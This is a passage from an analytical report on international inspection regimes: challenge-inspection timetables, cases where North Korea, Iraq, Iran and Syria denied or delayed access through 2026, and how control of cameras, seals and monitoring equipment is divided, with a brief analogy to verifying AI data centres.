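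The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches the country. The accuser has already marked a perimeter around the suspected site on a map. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole of the original.

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets the timetable. The host must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on the final perimeter, and if they fail, the host's version stands. Inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of their arrival. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, a host that uses every permitted delay has five days to prepare.

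To make those days less useful, the team can watch the exits once it reaches the perimeter and inspect vehicles that leave. People on foot and private cars are exempt. The inspection itself may last 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

Inside the site, the host can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, and log off computers. It can also limit the inspectors to a number or percentage of the buildings, provided the inspectors choose which ones. A host that must protect one secret building can hardly rely on this limit, because the inspectors may pick that building. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

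No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Governments can ask each other for explanations first, and a state that requests an inspection risks revealing its intelligence sources or being left without proof if the inspectors find nothing. The council can consider charging a state some of the costs if it decides that the state abused the procedure. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody knows whether the timetable and the covers over sensitive equipment would work against a hostile host.

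### Restricted areas under the test-ban treaty

Under the test-ban treaty, which is still not in force, the Executive Council would vote to approve an inspection rather than to block one. Approval would need the support of at least 30 of its 51 members, so a state could prevent an inspection by persuading 22 members to vote against it or abstain.

According to *On-Site Inspections*, an American analysis of the treaty's inspection rules, the inspection area may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The host may close parts of it by declaring "restricted-access sites" of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, or 5% of the largest permitted area. It must leave at least 20 metres between sites and give each a clear boundary that inspectors can reach.

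These limits stop the host from closing one large block. In a square site of 4 square kilometres, nowhere is more than a kilometre from the edge. Inspectors can place their equipment at the boundary and look at open ground inside. An underground explosion causes small aftershocks and may release radioactive gas. Both can be detectable from some distance away, so inspectors could learn a good deal without entering the site.

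If inspectors can show that they need to go in, the host must let some of them enter for specific tasks, on terms the two sides negotiate. The host may cover unrelated equipment first. The treaty normally delays access to buildings until after the first 25 days, and even then inspectors must show that they cannot do the work from outside.

Yet the host makes "the final decision regarding access", taking its treaty obligations into account. It must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means, but it cannot be forced to open a particular site. The American analysis defends this discretion on the grounds that the United States might in exceptional cases need to deny access to protect sensitive information.

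### Iran and the 24 days

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), set a 24-day deadline for resolving disputes if Iran objected to a request for access to an undeclared site. The IAEA could still ask for access at 24 hours' notice under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying provisionally. Some critics mistook the deadline for a notice period and complained that Iran would have 24 days' warning.

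The agency first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for an explanation. As Alterman, in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*, points out, the deal set no deadline for Iran's reply, so Iran could have stalled before the clock started. If the reply did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the 24 days began:

| Days | What was to happen |
|---|---|
| 1–14 | Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or on another way to settle the question |
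| 15–21 | If they fail, the deal's Joint Commission considers the dispute and advises what Iran must do |
| 22–24 | Iran carries it out |

The commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could prevail without Russia or China if all five voted together. Alterman notes that Iran and any three others could block an inspection.

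The deal's wording was weak for a procedure meant to settle disputes. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the commission would only "advise" on the "necessary means". *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, published by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, called the commission's decisions binding. The deal gave Iran three days to carry them out, which supports that reading. If Iran refused, the commission had no inspectors of its own to send, but another party could have started the process for leaving the deal or restoring sanctions.

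Alterman also writes that the deal denied inspectors all access to military sites, but the deal's section on access did not exempt them. It did state that requests must not aim to interfere with Iran's military or other national security activities.

Whether 24 days would have been too long depended on what Iran might have wanted to hide. Uranium leaves particles that are hard to remove completely, so samples might have revealed an enrichment workshop even after weeks of cleaning. But Iran could have removed documents or computers in an afternoon. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* notes that the procedure was to last only 15 years, unlike the Additional Protocol.

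| Procedure | When inspectors get in | What the host can withhold | Who has the last word on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection, INFCIRC/153 | With no notice, or after at least 24 hours or a week | Places other than strategic points | Board or arbitrators |
| Special inspection, INFCIRC/153 | After consultation; no fixed limit | Additional access it has not agreed to | Board or arbitrators |
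| Additional Protocol | After at least 24 hours, or about two hours on a site already under inspection | Details in three protected categories | The IAEA decides which checks are necessary |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Within 108 hours of arrival | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | Negotiated on site; no right to refuse the inspection |
| Test-ban inspection (not in force) | Within 72 hours of arrival; buildings usually after 25 days | Up to 50 square kilometres, unless inspectors show a need to enter | The host |
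| 2015 Iran deal | Within 24 days of a disputed request | Access, if another method settled the question | Five of eight commission members |

### The American national security exceptions

The United States has reserved the right to refuse access altogether on national security grounds. It accepted IAEA safeguards voluntarily, since it had no duty to do so as a recognised nuclear-weapon state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in its rules that the country keeps a list of facilities eligible for inspection, and the IAEA chooses from that list.

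The American version of the Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, allows the United States not to apply it where doing so would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to places and information associated with them, and the US government decides what qualifies. Negotiators kept this kind of broad exception out of the standard protocol, under which states without nuclear weapons may limit access only for the three reasons listed in Article 7.

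The exclusion hardly hinders the IAEA's work in the United States, because the agency is not trying to find out whether the country has a nuclear weapons programme. It would defeat the purpose of inspections in a country that had promised not to have one, because that country would use the exclusion to hide any secret weapons programme.

The American exception for chemical weapons is harder to justify. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same terms as everyone else, and the convention does not let a state refuse an inspection on national security grounds. But Congress's 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The Senate also made it a condition of ratification that no samples leave the country for analysis, although the convention provides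 for analysis in laboratories abroad.

A president who used the national security exception to block a challenge inspection would probably put the United States in breach of the convention, even if American law allowed it. Other members could then claim the same right, and a state with an illegal stockpile would have a strong reason to. Managed access already lets a host cover secrets and offer inspectors another way to settle the question. The exception goes further by letting the president refuse an inspection without offering an alternative.

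## What happened when states closed their sites?

Iraq kept inspectors out of its Agriculture Ministry for about three weeks in 1992, and Iran kept them out of a building at Parchin for more than three and a half years. North Korea has never opened two places that inspectors asked to see in 1993. Some late visits still answered the inspectors' question, because uranium is hard to clean up and a large tunnel is hard to disguise, but late visits were of little use when the evidence was paper or equipment that the host could truck away.

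### North Korea's two waste sites

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb. Inspectors then took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so a laboratory can estimate when it was last purified. The samples indicated that North Korea had purified plutonium on at least three occasions. It had evidently produced more than it admitted, but nobody could tell whether the excess was grams or kilograms.

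Nuclear waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American satellite pictures revealed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea said they were military sites with no connection to nuclear work.

Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the Board of Governors had reaffirmed a year earlier that the agency may check for material a state has left out of its declaration. Some governments still dispute that authority. Rockwood answers that the negotiators of INFCIRC/153 rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material the state had reported.

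On 25 February the Board decided that access to the two sites was "essential and urgent", the test in paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliged it to accept safeguards. On 1 April the Board found, under paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons, and it referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but it kept the sites shut.

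In the spring of 1994 North Korea spoiled another source of evidence by unloading the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors set aside particular rods. The inspectors could have measured rods from known positions in the reactor to work out whether North Korea had replaced the fuel before, and so how much plutonium it could have extracted. The Board suspended technical aid in June, and North Korea responded by leaving the agency, though not yet the treaty.

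In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. It did not have to account fully for its past nuclear work until the new reactors were well advanced, and they never were. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and could confirm that the plants made no new plutonium. But the IAEA never learned how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992. American intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

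Another suspicion was easier to settle. In August 1998 press reports said American intelligence suspected North Korea of hiding a reactor or plutonium plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let an American team visit in May 1999, after months of talks and while the United States was sending food aid. The team found a large set of unfinished, empty tunnels whose layout did not suit a reactor. The nine-month wait did little harm, because North Korea could hardly have removed a reactor and reshaped the tunnels without satellites detecting the work.

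### North Korea expels its inspectors

The freeze collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped fuel oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the agency's seals at Yongbyon, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out. They left on 31 December. Ten days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. It claimed that one day's notice was enough because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

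The Board referred the case to the Security Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed sanctions aimed at the nuclear programme only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. By then North Korea had extracted enough plutonium for several weapons from the fuel rods that inspectors had been monitoring.

IAEA inspectors returned to North Korea in July 2007 to monitor another shutdown. North Korea barred them from its plutonium plant for about two weeks in the autumn of 2008, until the United States removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch. It tested a second bomb the following month, and no IAEA inspector has worked in the country since.

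The expulsions at least warned other governments that North Korea was about to use its plants for weapons. The inspectors had done what they could, but the response failed, and stronger rights of access to Yongbyon would not have improved it.

### Iraq's ministries and palaces

Iraq tried to keep UN inspectors away from evidence of its nuclear programme within months of the Gulf War. In June 1991 guards stopped a team at the gate of a military site at Fallujah. Inspectors watching another exit photographed a convoy leaving with calutrons, large machines that enrich uranium with magnets, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme in early July. In September inspectors found papers on nuclear weapons design in a Baghdad office building. They refused to give up the papers, and Iraq held them in the car park for four days before pressure from the Security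 Council led it to let them leave with the documents.

In July 1992 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM, the UN commission disarming it, search the Agriculture Ministry for archives on banned weapons. Inspectors watched the building from outside for over two weeks, until hostile crowds and an attack on one of them drove them away. Iraq admitted a team about a week later, but the team found nothing relevant. UNSCOM could not tell whether its information had been wrong or Iraq had removed the archives.

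The dispute over Saddam Hussein's palaces ended in much the same way. In late 1997 Iraq declared a group of "presidential sites" closed to inspectors. UN surveyors who mapped eight of them the following February counted more than a thousand buildings on about 31 square kilometres. On 23 February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, signed a memorandum that promised inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access throughout Iraq. It also provided for senior diplomats to accompany the inspectors at the eight sites.

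The procedure let Iraq have witnesses without putting any of the buildings off limits, but it made surprise almost impossible. When the inspectors toured the sites in late March and early April, they found no banned weapons and, in many buildings, hardly anything. Charles Duelfer, who led UNSCOM's experts, reported that Iraq had cleared out all the sites, and that those outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had moved things because they expected American air strikes. That was plausible, since the United States had been threatening strikes until the memorandum.

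Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons left by 2003, and probably had few or none in 1998, so an earlier visit might also have found none. But it would have been more convincing, and Iraq lost most of the benefit of opening the buildings by emptying them first.

The memorandum lasted less than six months. In August 1998 Iraq stopped inspections of new sites, and on 31 October it ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. It agreed to resume cooperation in November, as American bombers were preparing to attack. In December UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections, and the inspectors left hours before the bombing began.

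For almost four years after that, the UN had no weapons inspectors in Iraq. Security Council Resolution 1441 abolished the special rules for palaces shortly before inspectors returned in November 2002, and in early December a team entered a palace in Baghdad within minutes of arriving. By March 2003 the IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and Rockwood notes that this conclusion turned out to be right. But the inspectors had had less than four months to investigate what Iraq had done in their absence, and the American government did not wait for them to finish.

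### The building at Parchin

In November 2011 the IAEA published intelligence from member states suggesting that Iran had installed a large steel chamber at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, to test explosives of a kind useful in nuclear weapons. Inspectors had visited other buildings at Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing. In early 2012 the agency asked to see the building thought to hold the chamber, and Iran refused.

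From February 2012, satellite pictures showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, scraping away soil, laying asphalt and renovating the building. Iran said this was ordinary construction. It agreed to a visit only in July 2015, under a confidential arrangement made alongside the nuclear deal.

Iranian technicians took the samples at Parchin in September 2015, and Iran said no inspectors were in the room. The IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said the agency had monitored the work and could vouch for the samples. He visited the building on 20 September and found it empty. Critics objected that Iran, the party under suspicion, had collected the evidence. The objection has some merit, but such samples can be good evidence if the agency chooses where to wipe, watches the wiping and takes charge of the cloths afterwards. Because the arrangement is secret, outsiders can't judge how well the agency did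 this.

The samples contained two particles of apparently processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used uranium there. In December 2015, the agency reported that its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building as a chemical store. It also found no chamber, and it concluded that Iran's work on the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. Any harm from letting Iranians collect the samples was probably much smaller.

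The Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work that month, which allowed the nuclear deal to take effect. As with North Korea in 1994, governments accepted an incomplete account of past nuclear work in return for better control over current work.

### Traces that outlasted the delay

In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more places in Iran under the Additional Protocol. It suspected that Iran had processed uranium at one, at Varamin near Tehran, until 2003 and had tested explosives at the other, near Abadeh. Iran refused, arguing that the questions came from Israeli intelligence. On 19 June the IAEA's Board called on Iran to cooperate, with 25 members in favour and Russia and China against. Iran agreed on 26 August and opened one site within days and the other in September.

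The resolution may have worked because, at the time, Iran wanted European governments to resist an American attempt to restore UN sanctions.

Samples from both places contained particles of processed uranium, although Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004. The agency eventually concluded that Varamin had been an undeclared pilot plant. In 2023 it accepted that Iran's explanation for the particles from the other site, an old mine, was possible. The samples could not always show why uranium had been present.

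Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert at Dair Alzour in September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building before admitting inspectors in June 2008, but they still found uranium particles. Syria then refused further visits to the site and access to three other places that might have been connected with it. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded, partly from pictures taken before the bombing, that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The IAEA's Board referred Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action. Syria did not let inspectors take samples at those other places until 2024. The IAEA found uranium particles at one of them. After the Syrian government fell that December, the new authorities allowed a return visit.

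### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attacks before the fighting stopped on 24 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its parliament passed, citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

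On 9 September 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Within a day they disagreed about what it meant. The New Region's *IAEA chief hails nuclear inspection agreement with Iran* (2025) reports that Grossi told the Board it covered "all facilities and installations in Iran", while Araghchi said that it "does not create access" and that access was still to be negotiated. Both descriptions could be accurate if the document set out a procedure for every site but left Iran to approve each visit, in which case it would have given inspectors very little.

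Inspectors returned to many of the sites that the strikes had not affected, as Grossi told the Board that November (IAEA, 2025), but they never reached the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution on Iran's cooperation, and Araghchi declared the Cairo understanding terminated. He blamed the resolution, but the agency had reported eight days earlier that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the understanding (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*), so the Board lost little by passing it.

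On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader. Agence France-Presse mentions hits on nuclear facilities during this war (*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, Al-Monitor, 2026), while Reuters reports no major strikes on them since June 2025 (*US, European countries urge Iran at IAEA meeting to let inspections resume*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the later damage was minor.

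In June 2026, a 14-point memorandum between the United States and Iran briefly offered a way to resume inspections. Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports. The two sides had again interpreted a document in opposite ways, and by early July President Trump said that the memorandum appeared to be over.

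On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Niger) voted against, and eight abstained, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026). The referral also concerned the older investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Council discussed Iran on 27 October, when Grossi appealed for access, but it had announced no new penalty by early December.

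### What the agency no longer knows

The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% usual in weapons. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, which gives Grossi's figure of up to ten weapons if Iran enriched the material further.

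Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, according to the Associated Press, but they have not seen Iran's since the June 2025 attack. All Israel News reports that a year after the strikes, the agency told its members it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The figure of 440.9 kilograms therefore describes Iran's stockpile before the bombing. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some.

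The agency confirmed in February 2026 that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to ThePrint. In November it reported regular traffic at the tunnel entrance and asked to count the material there as soon as possible. Satellite pictures cannot show what the vehicles carry, but Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, presume that the agency fears Iran is moving uranium to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

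Iran told the agency about the new plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it on the day Israel attacked. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

Accounts differ on which sites inspectors have visited since the strikes. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that they had visited only the Bushehr power plant, but Grossi had said a year earlier that they had visited many undamaged sites. Bushehr was certainly the only site they visited in the latest quarter, from 12 to 15 September. The plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so inspectors learned nothing there about the missing stockpile. On 7 December, Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that the supreme leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has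 not authorized talks*, 2026).

### Can inspections go on under threat of attack?

Iran argues that the attacks, and the threat of more, have made normal inspections impossible. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" (Davenport and Rostampour, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had demanded an agreed protocol for inspecting sites in wartime (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). Iran also said in November that it had no guarantee that attackers would not use the inspectors' findings, since the United States would learn of them as a member of the Board.

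The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access, and the agency says it could resume work at short notice.

The agency has the better legal case. INFCIRC/153 has no clause that lets a state suspend inspections because another state has attacked it, and a national law cannot override an international agreement. But INFCIRC/153 also has no procedure for inspecting a bombed plant, so Iran's request for one was reasonable. The agency and Iran could settle issues such as unexploded bombs and collapsed tunnels site by site.

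The fear of another attack is harder to dismiss. CNN reported in October 2026 that American plans for renewed strikes included nuclear sites (cited in Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls*). Even an honest Iran would have good reason not to tell the Board where it keeps its uranium. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, the agency sent governments its report confirming what the Isfahan tunnels had held. Nothing suggests that the report guided any strike, and diplomats had already pointed to the tunnels, but Iran almost certainly noticed the timing.

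Other Iranian demands have little to do with safety. In late November Eslami ruled out inspections as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran is evidently also using access to bargain, but that does not prove it is hiding work on a weapon.

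As a compromise, inspectors could verify the uranium stockpile at a place Iran chose, and Grossi could report only the total to the Board, without the location. Iran would have to trust the agency's staff to keep the location secret, and it might have to move the material where satellites could see it. Neither side is known to have proposed this.

### What the Board and the Security Council can do

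The IAEA Board of Governors can act by majority vote, so no single government can block it. It can make a finding under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, as it did against North Korea in 1993, without showing that the state has made a weapon or diverted any uranium. This matters when a state closes a site, because the refusal may keep inspectors from finding evidence of either.

Paragraph 22 exempts these findings from arbitration, so a state cannot delay a referral by demanding a tribunal. No safeguards dispute is known to have gone to arbitration.

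After a finding, the Board can cut off the agency's technical aid, ask for the return of materials supplied through it, and report the state to the Security Council. The agency's members can also suspend the state's membership rights. These penalties have little effect on a state that receives little aid, and the Board cannot force a state to let inspectors in. A state may also leave the NPT on three months' notice, as North Korea threatened to do within weeks of the Board's first deadline.

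The Board can refer a case to the Security Council without being hostile. Rockwood recounts that in 1992 Romania's new government disclosed that its communist predecessor had broken the rules, and the Board reported the case to the Council "for information purposes".

The Security Council can order a state to admit inspectors and can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this. After the Board reported Iran to it in 2006, Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions. The sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but it kept enriching uranium and opened Parchin only nine years after the report. In 2026 Russia and China said the new referral had no legal basis.

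The 2015 nuclear deal for a time prevented permanent members of the Council from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was in serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month over Russian and Chinese objections. The threat of sanctions had helped to produce the Cairo understanding, but Iran called the understanding void once they returned. An automatic penalty can take effect even when the Council is divided, but the state then has less reason to cooperate.

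### What delay destroyed

| Place | How long inspectors waited | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Baghdad nuclear papers, 1991 | Four days, with the papers in their hands | Iraq had been designing a nuclear weapon |
| Iraq's Agriculture Ministry, 1992 | About three weeks | Nothing; doubt remained |
| North Korea's waste sites | Since February 1993 | Nothing; they never got in |
| Iraq's presidential sites, 1998 | Over three months | No weapons, but Iraq had emptied the buildings |
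| Kumchang-ri, 1999 | About nine months | Empty tunnels and no reactor |
| Parchin, 2015 | More than three and a half years | Two uranium particles; doubt remained |
| Varamin and the site near Abadeh, 2020 | Seven to eight months | Uranium had been at both places |
| Dair Alzour, Syria, 2008 | Nine months after the bombing | Uranium traces; very likely a reactor |
| Iran's bombed sites | Since June 2025 | Nothing yet |

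How much inspectors learned depended on whether the host could remove the evidence without leaving a trace, and whether anyone was watching while it tried. The length of the wait mattered little. Inspectors learned more at Varamin, sixteen years after Iran had demolished the buildings, than at the Agriculture Ministry after three weeks. At Fallujah, guards refused them entry but could not hide the removal of evidence, because the inspectors could see another exit.

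Inspectors who get access can still account for Iran's uranium if Iran shows them all of it, since they can weigh the cylinders and test their contents. If Iran shows them only part and says the bombs buried or scattered the rest, the agency may spend years trying to check the claim.

An AI data centre is more like the ministry than Varamin. A host could delete the record of a forbidden training run in minutes, carry away the model's weights on a few drives, and truck out racks of chips within days. None of these actions would leave a trace like a uranium particle. Inspectors shut out of a data centre would therefore need cameras already running inside it, or copies of its records already stored elsewhere.

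## Who controls the monitoring equipment?

A camera that keeps running after the host bars inspectors is useful only if they can obtain its footage and trust it. In 2021 Iran let IAEA cameras continue filming its nuclear workshops but kept the recordings, and in 2022 it removed 27 cameras. Hosts also have reason to worry about monitoring equipment, since the UN inspectors' relay stations in Iraq contained hidden antennas.

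Control of a device consists of at least seven powers, which different people can hold.

| Power | What the host could do with it | What the inspectors' side could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Build the device | Make it report what suits the host | Hide a transmitter in it |
| Install it | Place it where it misses forbidden activity | Place it where it picks up unrelated secrets |
| Open and examine it | Alter it, or learn how to deceive it | Recover secrets it has stored |
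| Maintain it | Swap a part during a repair | Swap a part during a repair |
| Hold its recordings | Delete or withhold them | Search them for secrets or pass them on |
| Send its data out | Cut the connection | Send more than the two sides agreed |
| Switch it off | Create a gap at a convenient moment | Stop the host's work, if the device controls the host's machines |

The host always keeps some control over a device in its own building, because it can cut the electricity or block a camera's view whatever the agreement says. Inspectors can't prevent this, so they try to make sure they would notice it.

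### Authentication and certification

Each side wants to check a monitoring device before relying on it. Inspectors authenticate the device to check that it reports accurately, and the host certifies it to check that it is safe and does not collect or leak secrets. The two checks conflict because both may involve opening the device, and whoever had it last could have altered it.

Suppose inspectors bring a radiation detector that they have tested at home. The host's engineers want to take it apart before it goes near a secret object. When the inspectors get it back, they can't be sure that it is still the device they tested, but if they open it again, the host will want to repeat its own check. After the measurement, the detector may have a secret stored in it, so the host won't let it leave, and the inspectors may never be able to examine the device that produced their result.

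The best-known attempts to solve this problem come from nuclear disarmament. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for inspectors to confirm that closed containers held plutonium from weapons without learning anything about the weapons' design. They developed an "information barrier", equipment that makes a full measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows the inspectors only a green or a red light. The inspectors would learn whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether the container held more than a certain amount. The initiative ended before any state used the system.

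Britain and Norway took up the idea in 2007 and built an information barrier together. In 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played the inspectors.

Joint design reduces the conflict because both sides know what every part is for. It works best with simple equipment, which has fewer places to hide anything. The parties can make ten identical units, for example, and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and several others to take home and dismantle. The dismantled units would show whether the host had altered all ten, and the inspectors would probably not have picked a single altered unit for the measurement. The host can dismantle some units too, and the unit used near its secrets never has to leave the site.

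Random selection can't reveal a weakness that both sides missed in the shared design. It may also fail if one side tampered with a part at the factory in a way that dismantling doesn't reveal, since every unit would contain the bad part. This risk is small for a simple detector but large for a modern computer chip.

Once the parties have chosen a unit, they need to know that nobody has opened it since. A tamper-indicating enclosure shows marks if someone forces it, and a seal does the same for a door or lid. The IAEA uses, among other types, a fibre-optic seal whose image an inspector compares with an earlier one. Electronic seals record every opening and closing. None of these keeps a determined person out, and a broken seal shows only that somebody could have interfered. Operators sometimes break a seal for a good reason, such as a water leak that threatens electrical equipment.

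### What safeguards agreements allow

Paragraph 74(d) of INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA a general right to use surveillance and containment, which in practice means cameras and seals. Under paragraph 75, the agency may arrange to use its own equipment, but may install equipment or apply seals only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements", the detailed rules it negotiates with each state. A state that has accepted inspections can therefore still bargain over individual cameras. If it refuses one, the agency can send inspectors more often instead, as it did at Iran's Natanz plant in 2007.

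The IAEA's 2014 guide for states describes how the agency and the facility operator usually divide the work. The agency's technicians handle everything inside its sealed cabinets and sensor housings. The operator provides space, cabling, electricity and often the internet connection. The agency also asks for backup power, and it fits batteries, duplicate sensors and removable storage so that a power cut or a single fault won't stop the recording.

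By 2014 more than 280 monitoring systems around the world were connected to the agency over encrypted links. The guide calls sending a plant's data abroad "a matter for negotiation". If the state refuses, inspectors review the data at the plant and typically carry them to Vienna on a disc or flash drive. The Additional Protocol is firmer, since Article 14 requires a state to permit and protect communications from the agency's devices, including automatic transmissions. The state and the agency still settle the details in the Subsidiary Arrangements.

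A separate signal shows whether the equipment is working. When the signal stops, the agency asks the national authority to look into the fault, and the authority usually calls the plant. Resetting the server or modem solves most problems, so the operator under inspection often does the repair. Relying on the operator is less risky because the system stores its data and sends them once the connection returns, so a broken connection only delays the inspectors' information. If a camera stops recording, however, there is a gap in the record.

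The agency sometimes shares equipment, such as scales or radiation detectors, with the operator or the state. Sharing saves money and reduces staff exposure to radiation. The agency must authenticate the data from shared equipment before using them, for instance by sealing part of the system and testing it against a known standard. According to the guide, authentication shouldn't cost more than the sharing saves. An AI inspectorate would also have to decide whether to share equipment, since data centres already have security cameras and power meters.

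A camera can miss something even if its images are authentic. The guide describes a case in which workers brought in a toolbox that blocked part of a camera's view and was big enough to hold the nuclear items stored there. Inspectors lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of what has happened to monitored items, so the inventory had to be established again. This was costly but possible because the items were still there to count and measure.

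### The Iranian cameras

Iran's case shows what happens when inspectors can't repair a gap in monitoring by counting again. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had left in 2018. Under a temporary understanding with the agency, the cameras kept recording. Iran would store the recordings and hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions.

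In June 2021, apparent sabotage at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj, Iran, destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there. Iran did not return the camera's storage medium, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment*, and the agency asked Iran to find it and explain.

On 12 September, as Western governments considered a resolution criticising Iran at the IAEA's Board, Iran and the agency agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media. The IAEA (2021) reported that the full media would stay in Iran under "joint" seals of the agency and Iran's atomic energy organisation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*, the agency would see the recordings only if the 2015 deal was restored. Inspectors serviced equipment from 20 to 22 September but could not get into the Karaj workshop. Iran later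 let the agency install cameras at new workshops in Isfahan and Natanz.

The joint seals solved part of the problem, because neither side could open the recordings without the other finding out. Iran therefore did not have to fear that the agency would study them early. But Iran still held the recordings, and while it did, the agency could not see whether anything was wrong. If someone had destroyed them, the seals would have revealed it, but the recordings would still have been lost.

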